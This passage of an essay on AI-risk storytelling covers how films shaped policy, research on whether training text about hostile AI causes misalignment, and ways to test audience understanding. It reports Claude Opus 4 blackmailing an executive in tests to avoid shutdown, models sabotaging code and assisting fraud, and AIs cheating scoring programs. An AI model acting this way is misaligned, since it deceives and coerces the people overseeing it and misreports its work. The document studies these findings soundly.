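The calculation for the five-step story doesn't refute this, because other stories may lead to the same outcome. If ten mutually exclusive stories each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 30% chance that one of them will. The 80% figures were also invented, and with 95% for each step the original story would have a 77% chance. But people who believe that most routes lead to disaster have to argue for that separately, because a single story can't establish it, however well told. Yudkowsky, who named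 generalization from fictional evidence, presumably knows this.

The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king, even a beginner couldn't lose to it. An AI would have to acquire its pieces, and the film's best explanation of how it might do so is the child who hands a company to a friendly adult, an example the second researcher was right to insist on.

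A commissioner can reduce the confusion by leaving dates out of titles and paying for two short stories that reach the same ending by different routes. In *The Great Plan*, another prizewinner in the 2024 contest, a president announces a plan that an AI devised, the audience cheers, and the officials who carry it out are not allowed to ask what all the new data centers are for. Nobody in the story has to escape from anything. Someone who sees it alongside Sable's story is less likely to think that stopping one virus or locking one laboratory would be enough.

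## How fiction reaches officials, soldiers and engineers

A film that slightly changes its average viewer's mind has little effect on policy unless many people see it. But one viewer may be enough if that viewer is a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Surveys and experiments are little help in studying such people, because researchers can't randomly assign them to watch films, and an average over 1,000 adults is a poor guide to what one powerful person will do.

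That leaves individual cases, and the ones people remember are unusual. Journalists retell the story of a president who watched a thriller and changed a policy, but they don't write about presidents who watched one and changed nothing. Suppose 500 senior officials each watch 20 films a year, and one film in 50 is about computers or AI. That makes 200 viewings a year, and a few will come shortly before a related decision even if films have no influence. So for each case it is worth asking what else was already pushing officials toward the decision, and whether the decision dealt with the danger in the film.

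### WarGames and the 1984 directive on computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to The War Zone. At a meeting a few days later, he asked if anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while the defense experts tried not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine.

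The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Officials spent the next 15 months on memos and studies, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

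This is probably one of the clearest cases of a film leading to a policy. But The War Zone and /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* both rely on Kaplan for the story, so they don't independently confirm it.

Experts were also worried long before Reagan was. /Film mentions Willis Ware, an engineer who had been concerned about computer security for over a decade. *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, says that Ware also contributed to the script. If so, the warning took a roundabout route:

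1. Ware warned that outsiders could get into computers connected to a network.
2. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, used his advice to make the break-in realistic.
3. Reagan saw the film and asked Vessey about it.
4. Vessey found out that the danger was real.
5. Officials worked on a response, which became NSDD-145.

The film mattered at the third step, where it prompted the president to ask. Vessey took only a week to answer, which suggests that people in the government already knew about the problem. They might have got the president's attention without the film, perhaps years later, but we can't tell.

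Reagan also took up only part of the plot. He asked about the break-in, and the directive dealt with computer security, but the part closest to AI risk is the computer mistaking a game for a real war. A communicator who recommends a film to an official can't choose which part the official will raise later.

Agreement that the problem was real did not settle what to do about it, either. According to the MetaFilter post, the directive raised early concerns about the National Security Agency's role in overseeing databases.

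### Mission: Impossible and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. It also required agencies to write safety standards and guidance on labeling AI-generated content. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. Its villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

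So even in Reed's account, the film added to a worry that Biden may already have had. Boak and O'Brien also describe many other reasons for the order:

- Biden had seen AI-generated fake images of himself and his dog. He had also heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation.
- His science advisers had focused on AI at two meetings, and his cabinet had discussed it at two more.
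- AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments, which the order built on.
- The EU was close to finishing its AI law, Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety, and the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct the same day.
- Labor and civil rights groups wanted the order to address harms that AI was already causing.
- Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake.

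The order's contents don't suggest that the film influenced it either. The guidance on labeling AI content responds to fake images and cloned voices, not to an AI that sinks submarines, as the film's Entity does. Sharing test results might help against something like the Entity, but that measure also followed from the companies' commitments.

Many news outlets told a simpler story. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and the AV Club wrote in its headline that he had "apparently" started to take AI seriously after watching it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner collected such headlines for his newsletter. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, he points out that the articles under them added nothing about the order beyond what the Associated Press had reported. He thinks the film's role was "modest at best",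 and suspects that the fakes affected Biden more and the film affected Reed more. Drezner teaches a course that covers how popular culture informs policy, so he has no obvious reason to play down the film's role.

Biden's staff would almost certainly have written an order without the film, whereas Reagan's question began the work that led to NSDD-145. But the question would have had no effect if Vessey had come back without an answer. People who want to influence officials will rarely get to write the films those officials watch, but they can be ready with an accurate answer when an official asks whether a film's plot could happen.

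### Lawmakers who cite Asimov

Some lawmakers look to fiction for solutions as well as warnings. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two laws. The European Parliament referred to the Three Laws in a 2017 resolution on robotics, and in 2020 a French member of parliament unsuccessfully proposed adding them to the preamble of France's constitution.

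EUIdeas' *Science Fiction and AI* (2021) suggests that policymakers turn to stories when they struggle to understand a technology they have to regulate. Asimov's Three Laws are clear, logical and easy to remember, unlike most technical reports on AI.

*Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023) points out that Asimov's stories are about his laws of robotics failing. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order and the law requiring the robot to protect itself balance out, so it circles the pool while the men run out of time. One of them finally puts himself in danger so that the law against letting humans come to harm overrides the other two.

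De Cooman and Petit conclude that building rules into machines can fail, that people then need common sense and ingenuity to fix the problem, and that such rules don't replace real law. That is a good lesson for lawmakers. The story is also a decent introduction to alignment, because the men in it gave a reasonable order and didn't foresee what the robot would do with it. When an official mentions the Three Laws, the speaker can ask what happens in the stories.

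### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The term "killer robots" hardly changed Americans' opinions in the survey experiments, but the campaigners who use it also have to persuade diplomats and military experts. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Charli Carpenter (2016) studied the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Scholars often claimed that popular culture affects global policy but rarely checked by watching policy being made, so she interviewed leading advocates and observed the campaign's main events.

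Some campaigners used films. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote a post for its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Later that year she wrote another for Human Rights Watch, with a title about how science fiction might become reality. Other advocates chose drier language. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report with "killer robots" in its title, while the disarmament group Article 36 called for a ban on "autonomous armed robots", a phrase that describes much the same weapons but doesn't sound like a film.

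The association also caused problems for the campaign. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter writes that people accused it of "Hollywood paranoia". A writer for NBC News asked whether hysteria about a robot apocalypse could hold back technology that might save lives. At a conference, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who supports autonomous weapons, criticized the campaigners for relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a security expert, opened his own slideshow with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

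Carpenter draws on constitutive theories, which hold that stories help to shape what people take an issue to be, whether or not those stories cause any particular decision. For instance, a diplomat may find it natural to discuss a missile system, a drone and a walking robot at the same meeting because films have made "killer robots" a familiar category. Carpenter's interviews and observation suit this kind of influence because they can show people thinking in such categories. Neither method can establish whether governments would have held the same talks without *The Terminator*, and advocates may not know, or want to say, how much films influenced them.

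### Terminators in military thinking

Military officials use the same films to argue about whether to build such weapons. Ian Reynolds (2023) collected US examples in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked how people could tell what was in the mind of a machine able to kill, and what adversaries would do with one. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the US should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and these make faster decisions, even if they are bad ones.

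The same film can therefore lead a campaigner to think nobody should have Terminators and a defense official to worry about being the only one without them. Reynolds fears that such talk makes faster weapons development look like the way to become safer.

Work's question raises a real problem even without the film. If a rival's weapons react faster than people can, a country that keeps people in charge of every decision may be at a disadvantage. But "Terminators" suggests enemy machines that work very well, whereas in the films the military loses control of its own system.

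Reynolds also thinks these references hide how armies are starting to use AI. When he wrote, Palantir said that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine, and the Pentagon's Project Maven was using AI to process and analyze data. Both can affect who gets killed, though neither looks like a robot with red eyes. An officer who is watching for Terminators may not notice how much a targeting decision already depends on software.

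Other officials mention science fiction to contrast AI with it. General John Shanahan told Congress, "We have to have people believe it's real and not just science fiction." He was worried about skeptics, who wouldn't believe in the technology until they saw it work.

Reynolds shows how officials talk, but quotations can't show that films changed what officials bought or built. Selva and Work may have picked a familiar name for a worry they already had. Reynolds also accepts that fictional scenarios can help analysts escape fixed ways of thinking, though a role-play exercise is probably better for that than a film.

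### Do films bias lawmakers toward regulation?

Some people have the opposite worry to Reynolds, that films lead to too much caution. They argue that decades of films about murderous computers have taught audiences to see AI negatively, and that lawmakers may respond with a moratorium or a licensing system. A moratorium could be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer the status quo. Licensing could stifle innovation and make companies less competitive. On this view, lawmakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they decide anything.

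The first step of this argument is weak. Brewer and colleagues' national survey found no general hostility to AI among people who watched a lot of science fiction. In Young and Carpenter's survey, fans were more opposed than other respondents only to autonomous weapons, which are meant to kill.

These surveys covered the public, and lawmakers could be different. Some people do base policy arguments on films. The Answer Detroit's *4 films that show how humans can fortify* finds the same lessons in several films, such as that AI often surprises its creators and that corporate greed fuels mistrust, and cites this as the reason light regulation in the US is risky. But films may agree because screenwriters like the same plots, so the conclusion, which may be right, needs evidence from real companies.

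It is also unclear which way a lawmaker should correct for the influence of films. Some viewers become more afraid of AI after watching them, others dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot, and a defense official may want more autonomous weapons because of *The Terminator*. A lawmaker who discounted every worry that resembled a film could easily end up less accurate than before. It makes more sense to weigh the drawbacks of a moratorium directly, since they don't depend on which films its supporters have seen.

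By 2026, people who favored regulation could point to evidence other than fiction. TheWrap credited *Terminator 2* with raising the threat in 1991, but said that warnings from people who work on AI had made it real. It cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon could be wrong, but lawmakers can question him about his reasons.

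### When a warning becomes a design brief

Engineers can build a technology they see in a film without waiting for a law. In *The Future Is Now*, David Kirby (2010) calls some technologies on screen "diegetic prototypes", prototypes that exist inside the world of a story. According to a passage from Kirby on Near Future Laboratory's *Lab Coats In Hollywood*, they show large audiences a technology's "need, viability and benevolence". The audience sees a character with a problem, a device that solves it, and people who use the device without coming to harm. Unlike a real prototype, which may fail during a demonstration, the device in the film works whenever the script requires it to.

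In an interview with the Walker Art Center, Kirby distinguishes this from another reason scientists advise filmmakers, which is to warn people. He compares bleak films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a future he can still avoid. One film can do both. In *Minority Report* (2002), police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed, and the system turns out to be flawed, but the film also made controlling a computer with hand gestures look wonderful. *Precog visions*, a study of how the technology press covered the film, argues that some of the film's inventions worked as prototypes of this kind. It looks at gesture control, targeted advertising and predictive policing, which is closest to what the film warned about.

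The best-known AI example is *Her* (2013). A lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. She sorts his email, makes him laugh and seems devoted to him. Then he learns that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with 641 of them, and eventually she leaves.

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could converse in a warm, playful voice, and Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson voiced an AI. Many listeners thought one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded like Johansson. She then revealed that Altman had asked her to voice the system the previous September and that she had declined. OpenAI said that another actress had voiced Sky in her own natural voice and that it hadn't meant to imitate Johansson, but it stopped using the voice.

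Altman's post and his request to Johansson are good evidence that he had *Her* in mind, at least when he chose the assistant's voice and how to present it. But they don't show that OpenAI built a voice assistant because of the film. Apple released Siri two years before *Her*, and a company with a popular chatbot had obvious commercial reasons to add speech.

People also disagree about whether *Her* is a warning. Students in Budapest named it as one of their few hopeful examples. But Ali Crawford of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Science Fiction Won't Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will* (2025), includes it among stories that show how corporate systems quietly reshape people's behavior and autonomy. An engineer who liked the film could want to build Samantha without having missed an obvious warning, since she makes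 Theodore's life better for much of the film.

If the machine in a cautionary story about AI is appealing for an hour and goes wrong only at the end, engineers can copy the first hour and assume they will avoid the ending. The warning is harder to ignore if the appealing feature causes the harm. In *Her*, Samantha can talk to thousands of people at once because she is software, which is also why Theodore can't have her to himself. After a screening for engineers, a speaker could ask which part of the AI they would most like to build, and then whether they could build it without the part that went wrong.

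## How stories about hostile AI affect the AI systems trained on them

Developers train AI on text that includes novels, scripts and plot summaries about murderous computers. Some researchers think this makes real AI systems behave worse. If they are right, a warning about rogue AI could slightly increase the danger it describes, and its writer would have to weigh that against the good the warning does.

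### How a model could pick up the role

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, begins as a program for continuing text. Developers give it a vast collection of documents and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next, which they call pretraining. They then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant, which they call post-training. Stories could affect its behavior as follows:

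1. In much of the text about AI, the AI lies to people, resists being switched off or takes over.
2. During pretraining, the model learns that these are likely continuations when a text is about an AI.
3. Developers tell the finished model that it is an AI.
4. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model continues the way such texts usually go. If it can send emails or run programs, the continuation has real effects.

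Stories about hostile AI can affect a model trained on them without the model being frightened by *The Terminator* or inspired by HAL, just as a phone can suggest "birthday" after "happy" without feeling any emotion.

A model can also pick up behavior from a description of it alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

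In a March 2025 essay, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a hypothesis he called self-fulfilling misalignment, in which an AI model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI behaving badly. That text includes blog posts and research papers as well as fiction. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that much of the misbehavior in real models closely matched what people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may find only what they already expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the behavior.

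### Training models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. Alignment pretraining means choosing pretraining text to influence how a model will behave. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed, including passages about evil characters such as HAL. They trained other models on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either well or badly.

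The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, for example, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before and after post-training, on the questions whose scenarios the added documents covered:

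| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 47% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good examples added only in the last tenth or so | 6% | 20% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. They also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on another 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Bad examples made no difference to those questions when added throughout pretraining, but they did when added late.

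The increase from 45% to 51% is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most affected by which option came first. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, this effect pulls its score toward 50%, so part of its gap from the filtered model may reflect difficulty interpreting the question. The 67% result from the late additions is harder to explain this way because it is well above chance.

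After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout surprisingly behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples late, the model still behaved worse than the ordinary one after post-training, but the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 6.

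This is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's answers, because the researchers controlled what each model read. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful AI agent would do, because the models answered multiple-choice questions and didn't carry out any plan. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

The rates also don't measure the effect of fiction by itself, because the invented documents included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts alongside science fiction and film plots. When the researchers tested positive fiction separately, it did much worse than the documents written for the test scenarios. Some of it was old novels with an AI added, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and Huck's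 companion presumably never faced a situation like those in the tests, such as designing a successor.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. From the messages, the model could learn that the company planned to shut it down, and infer that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, the model blackmailed the executive up to 96% of the time.

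In May 2026, Anthropic announced on X that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews called this text "stories" in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), while The Indian Express called it "internet posts" in *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's technical account, that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

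They offer several pieces of evidence:

- **Post-training didn't seem to cause the behavior.** Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes running a reduced form of its post-training on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. This suggests that the behavior came from pretraining, and that post-training had failed to remove it. At the time, most of that training consisted of chats, and the model in the blackmail test was using tools on its own.
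- **The AI's name mattered.** In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers think the model was falling back on what it expected of AIs in general.
- **Good stories helped.** Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, a mixture of such stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about those principles survived further training.

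Together, these results make it plausible that a model's expectations about AI characters affect what it does. They are much weaker evidence about where those expectations came from, because a remedy doesn't have to reverse the cause. For example, Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehavior fell from 22% to 3% or less. That drop doesn't show that Claude had resorted to blackmail because its earlier training lacked such conversations.

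A better test would be to train the same model with and without science fiction and compare the blackmail rates. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment, which would be expensive with a large model. Anthropic also has some incentive to favor an explanation that puts part of the blame on fiction, though it acknowledges that its own post-training fell short.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models from the leading developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other tests.

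### Explanations that don't need science fiction

Even if training text is to blame, the text may not be fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's safety research, probably because its training text included published transcripts of that research. No one has shown as direct a link between a model's behavior and stories about HAL or Skynet.

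Post-training may also matter more than anything in a model's earlier training data. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an existing model of similar size with more extensive post-training, on the same questions. It chose the misaligned action about 14% of the time, close to the 12% for their model with good examples added throughout. OLMo 3 differs in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that post-training was the reason. Some evidence also suggests that the effects of post-training can wear off. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material moved models back toward their earlier tendencies.

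Another objection is that an AI with a goal might resist shutdown even if it had never read any stories, as instrumental convergence predicts. A science fiction writer argued in a comment on Transformer that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because it makes sense from the AI's perspective. Claude's reasoning in the blackmail test seems to fit this explanation. In one example, it had the goal of serving American interests and noted that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". But a model could also have learned to write that sentence from the many essays that explain instrumental convergence, so the transcript is consistent with both explanations.

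The experiments are slightly more informative. Changing the AI's name made a difference, which it shouldn't have if goals were the whole explanation. The small models in *Alignment Pretraining* could barely plan, though, and goals could become more important as models get better at planning.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a more mundane problem. Current AIs often cheat to score well, for example by writing a program that works only on the test cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise trying to fool a scoring program. Few films have a villain with this motive, and training that rewards high scores could produce the behavior without any influence from stories. However, Anthropic's preliminary research found that training a model on documents about such cheating made it cheat more, so text may also contribute.

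### Choices for writers and publishers

Someone who has written a story about a dangerous AI could publish it as usual, label it so developers can leave it out of training, or write stories about AI behaving well.

One story is a tiny part of a model's training data. At about 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) per English word, the bad examples that Tice and colleagues added throughout pretraining were equivalent to more than 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Even that amount raised the rate by only six points, and the increase did not persist after post-training. Material added late in training had a larger effect, but developers, not novelists, decide what goes in then. A story that helps even a few hundred people understand a misspecified goal is therefore very likely worth publishing, though nobody has measured the benefit to readers and the effect on models on a common scale.

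A researcher who publishes the details of a monitoring system, or hundreds of transcripts of a model deceiving its testers, has more reason to be careful than a novelist who writes about hostile AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues for keeping discussions of security measures out of training text, so that an AI would have to work out for itself how to get around them and might make mistakes that people could catch.

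A publisher can put a label in a web page's code, where AI developers' software can find it but readers won't notice it. This costs almost nothing, and the public still gets the whole warning. But the label works only if developers respect it, and reviews, quotations and pirated copies won't include it.

Developers may also not want to remove such text, because a model that has read little about AI risk would probably be worse at explaining it to a student or an official. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples. Removing harmful documents one at a time may not be enough, because a model can combine individually harmless clues and infer a much broader character from them, as Qureshi explains in a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans.

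Labels could be useful even without filtering. In conditional pretraining, developers mark stories as good or bad examples of AI behavior and train the model not to act on the bad ones. The model may then recognize other, unmarked bad examples. A writer who wants to help could label a story with a description of its contents and let developers decide what to do with it.

One proposed remedy is to train AI systems on stories about AIs that cooperate with people. The AI Futures Project has suggested that giving an AI a million such stories would put it "in a great place", and one organization has already received $5,000 to explore an AI fiction publishing house for this purpose. The evidence is mixed, since these stories did poorly in Tice and colleagues' experiment and well in Anthropic's. The two experiments used different models, tests and stories. Anthropic's stories included the AI's reasons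 for its decisions, while many of Tice and colleagues' stories only gave the AI a pleasant role in an adventure about someone else.

If reasons are what matter, the most useful story may be one where an AI could deceive its makers, considers it and decides against it. Many of the successful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment took this form. People could learn from such a story too, because it has to show the temptation to deceive. But it could also leave them thinking that a clever AI will talk itself into being good, the false comfort that *Mass Effect* players may take from EDI. Evans warns that common remedies, such as diluting bad training data with good, may hide a model's misbehavior instead of removing it.

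Stories written to train AI systems don't need human readers. Anthropic had language models write about 12,000 of them for one experiment, and could add them at any stage of training. A charity with money for one film is better off making the film people need and leaving the training stories to developers.

Speakers may also hear the hypothesis used as a reason to stop talking about AI risk. The Indian Express began its report on Anthropic's announcement with "AI doomerism is not just making humans spiral". A speaker can agree that training text probably matters and point out that AI companies choose what to train on. If everyone stopped writing about rogue AI, the companies would still have a century of stories about robot uprisings to train on, and the public would hear less about whether the companies were handling them safely.

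## Testing whether a story improved understanding

Most tests of messages about AI risk measure how worried people are or how likely they think a catastrophe is. But a story can make people more worried and still leave them believing that a dangerous AI must be conscious or hate humans. A talk about *Mass Effect* that left someone newly afraid of AI but still holding that belief would count as a success in many of these tests.

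In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and compared their answers before and after. The readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But it was unclear whether they had become more likely to think humans could lose control of AI, a possibility central to the argument for AI risk.

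They also described a chatbot in more human terms than before. The researchers call the evidence for this change strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which means the data are less than three times as likely if the change was real as if it wasn't. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a slightly larger Bayes factor weak. This is only weak evidence that frightening texts encourage anthropomorphism, but the researchers would have missed it if they had asked only about worry.

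### What to ask

A good test measures several outcomes separately, since a story may change some and not others:

| Outcome | Sample item |
| --- | --- |
| Comprehension | "A city tells an AI system to reduce complaints about potholes. The system hides the complaint form. What went wrong?" (open answer) |
| Misconceptions | "An AI system would have to be conscious to resist being switched off." (agree or disagree) |
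| Likelihood | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 100 years?" (0–100%) |
| Timing | "If AI ever caused a catastrophe, what is the earliest you would expect it?" (within 10 years, 10–50 years, 50–100 years, later, never) |
| Policy support | "Should governments require outside safety tests of the most powerful AI systems, even if this delays useful products?" (0–100) |
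| Behavior | "In the past four weeks, have you discussed the risks of AI with anyone?" (asked at a follow-up) |

The comprehension question should describe a situation that appears in none of the texts being tested, because people can repeat the story of the Leviathans without being able to apply it. It should also be open-ended, since a list of possible answers would reveal the idea. Two people who don't know which text each participant read can mark the answers. They might give one point for saying that the system reduced complaints and another for saying that the city really wanted better roads.

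Hou and colleagues gave participants a reading test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. This made sense because they wanted to study people who had read the texts properly. In a test of understanding, the same rule would remove people who read the explanation but didn't understand it. A simple attention check, such as asking what the text was about, is a safer way to screen participants.

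Some of the misconceptions to test for can come from what skeptics say. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 8.8% of those who disagreed mentioned that AI would stay under our control, and 5% that it couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. The second reason mixes a misconception with a reasonable point, because a system that can't act on its own is less dangerous. A test item should therefore ask only about consciousness or only about hatred. Some items should be true statements, such as "An AI system could understand what people want and still not do it", because some people agree with everything.

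Different questions about likelihood can produce very different answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts them as aware of the risk if they mention AI, robots or computers. This avoids prompting people to think of AI, but it doesn't distinguish someone who is thinking of the Terminator from someone who can explain a misspecified goal.

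Support for regulation is also a poor measure of understanding. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, so even an excellent explanation could not raise that figure much. A question that mentions a drawback, such as delayed products, leaves more room for answers to change.

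Behavior is the hardest outcome to measure. People can easily say they would contact a politician, so it is better to ask them later what they have done, or to offer a link to further reading and count how many open it.

Concern is still worth measuring, but not as the only outcome. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025) report in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* that 19% of about 5,600 US adults didn't worry at all about AI's effects and 37% worried only a little. Researchers who use the same wording can check whether their participants were unusually worried to begin with.

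### Tests of news, arguments and talks

The Existential Risk Observatory ran some of the first tests of messages about extinction risk from AI. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered questions, read a news article or watched a video, and answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% either mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before.

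The Observatory's follow-up study in April 2023 tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans. The items, all nonfiction, included a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a shutdown of AI development. Average concern rose after each of the seven, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Neither study had a control group, so the changes may partly reflect people guessing what the researchers wanted. The first study's scoring was also biased toward finding an effect, because Georgiadis counted a rise in someone's estimate as an effect but grouped a fall with no change.

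AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds. Participants estimated the risk from AI before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rise was just 1.3 percentage points. A score that counted only the increases would have missed the 15% who lowered their estimates.

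AI Impacts included a control among its eleven arguments. It was presented as an argument about a threat to humanity but contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it raised their estimates less than most of the others. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI Impacts also asked people whether they understood the argument, but people can mistakenly think they did.

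Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The respondents had chosen to attend, the study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

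People who had heard only a little about the subject also became much more confident in their estimates. This could mean they understood the arguments better, but listeners can also become confident after a persuasive talk they haven't followed. Kestin and Soares didn't ask anyone to explain the arguments.

Hoes and Gilardi did include a randomly assigned control group when they tested headlines, but they too measured how people saw the risks rather than whether people could explain them.

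### Tests that used stories

Noah C. Wilson gave 100 people one of four texts, then asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. The texts were a story about gradually losing control of AI, an explanation of misspecified goals and instrumental convergence, one on expert opinion, and an analogy for superintelligence. The story scored 1.88 on average and the explanation scored 1.24, but the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant. With about 25 readers each, only a very large difference would have been easy to detect. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

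Even if a larger trial confirmed the difference, it wouldn't show that the story was the better text. Wilson didn't test whether readers could explain why an AI would resist being switched off, and readers of the other text may have been less worried but better able to explain it.

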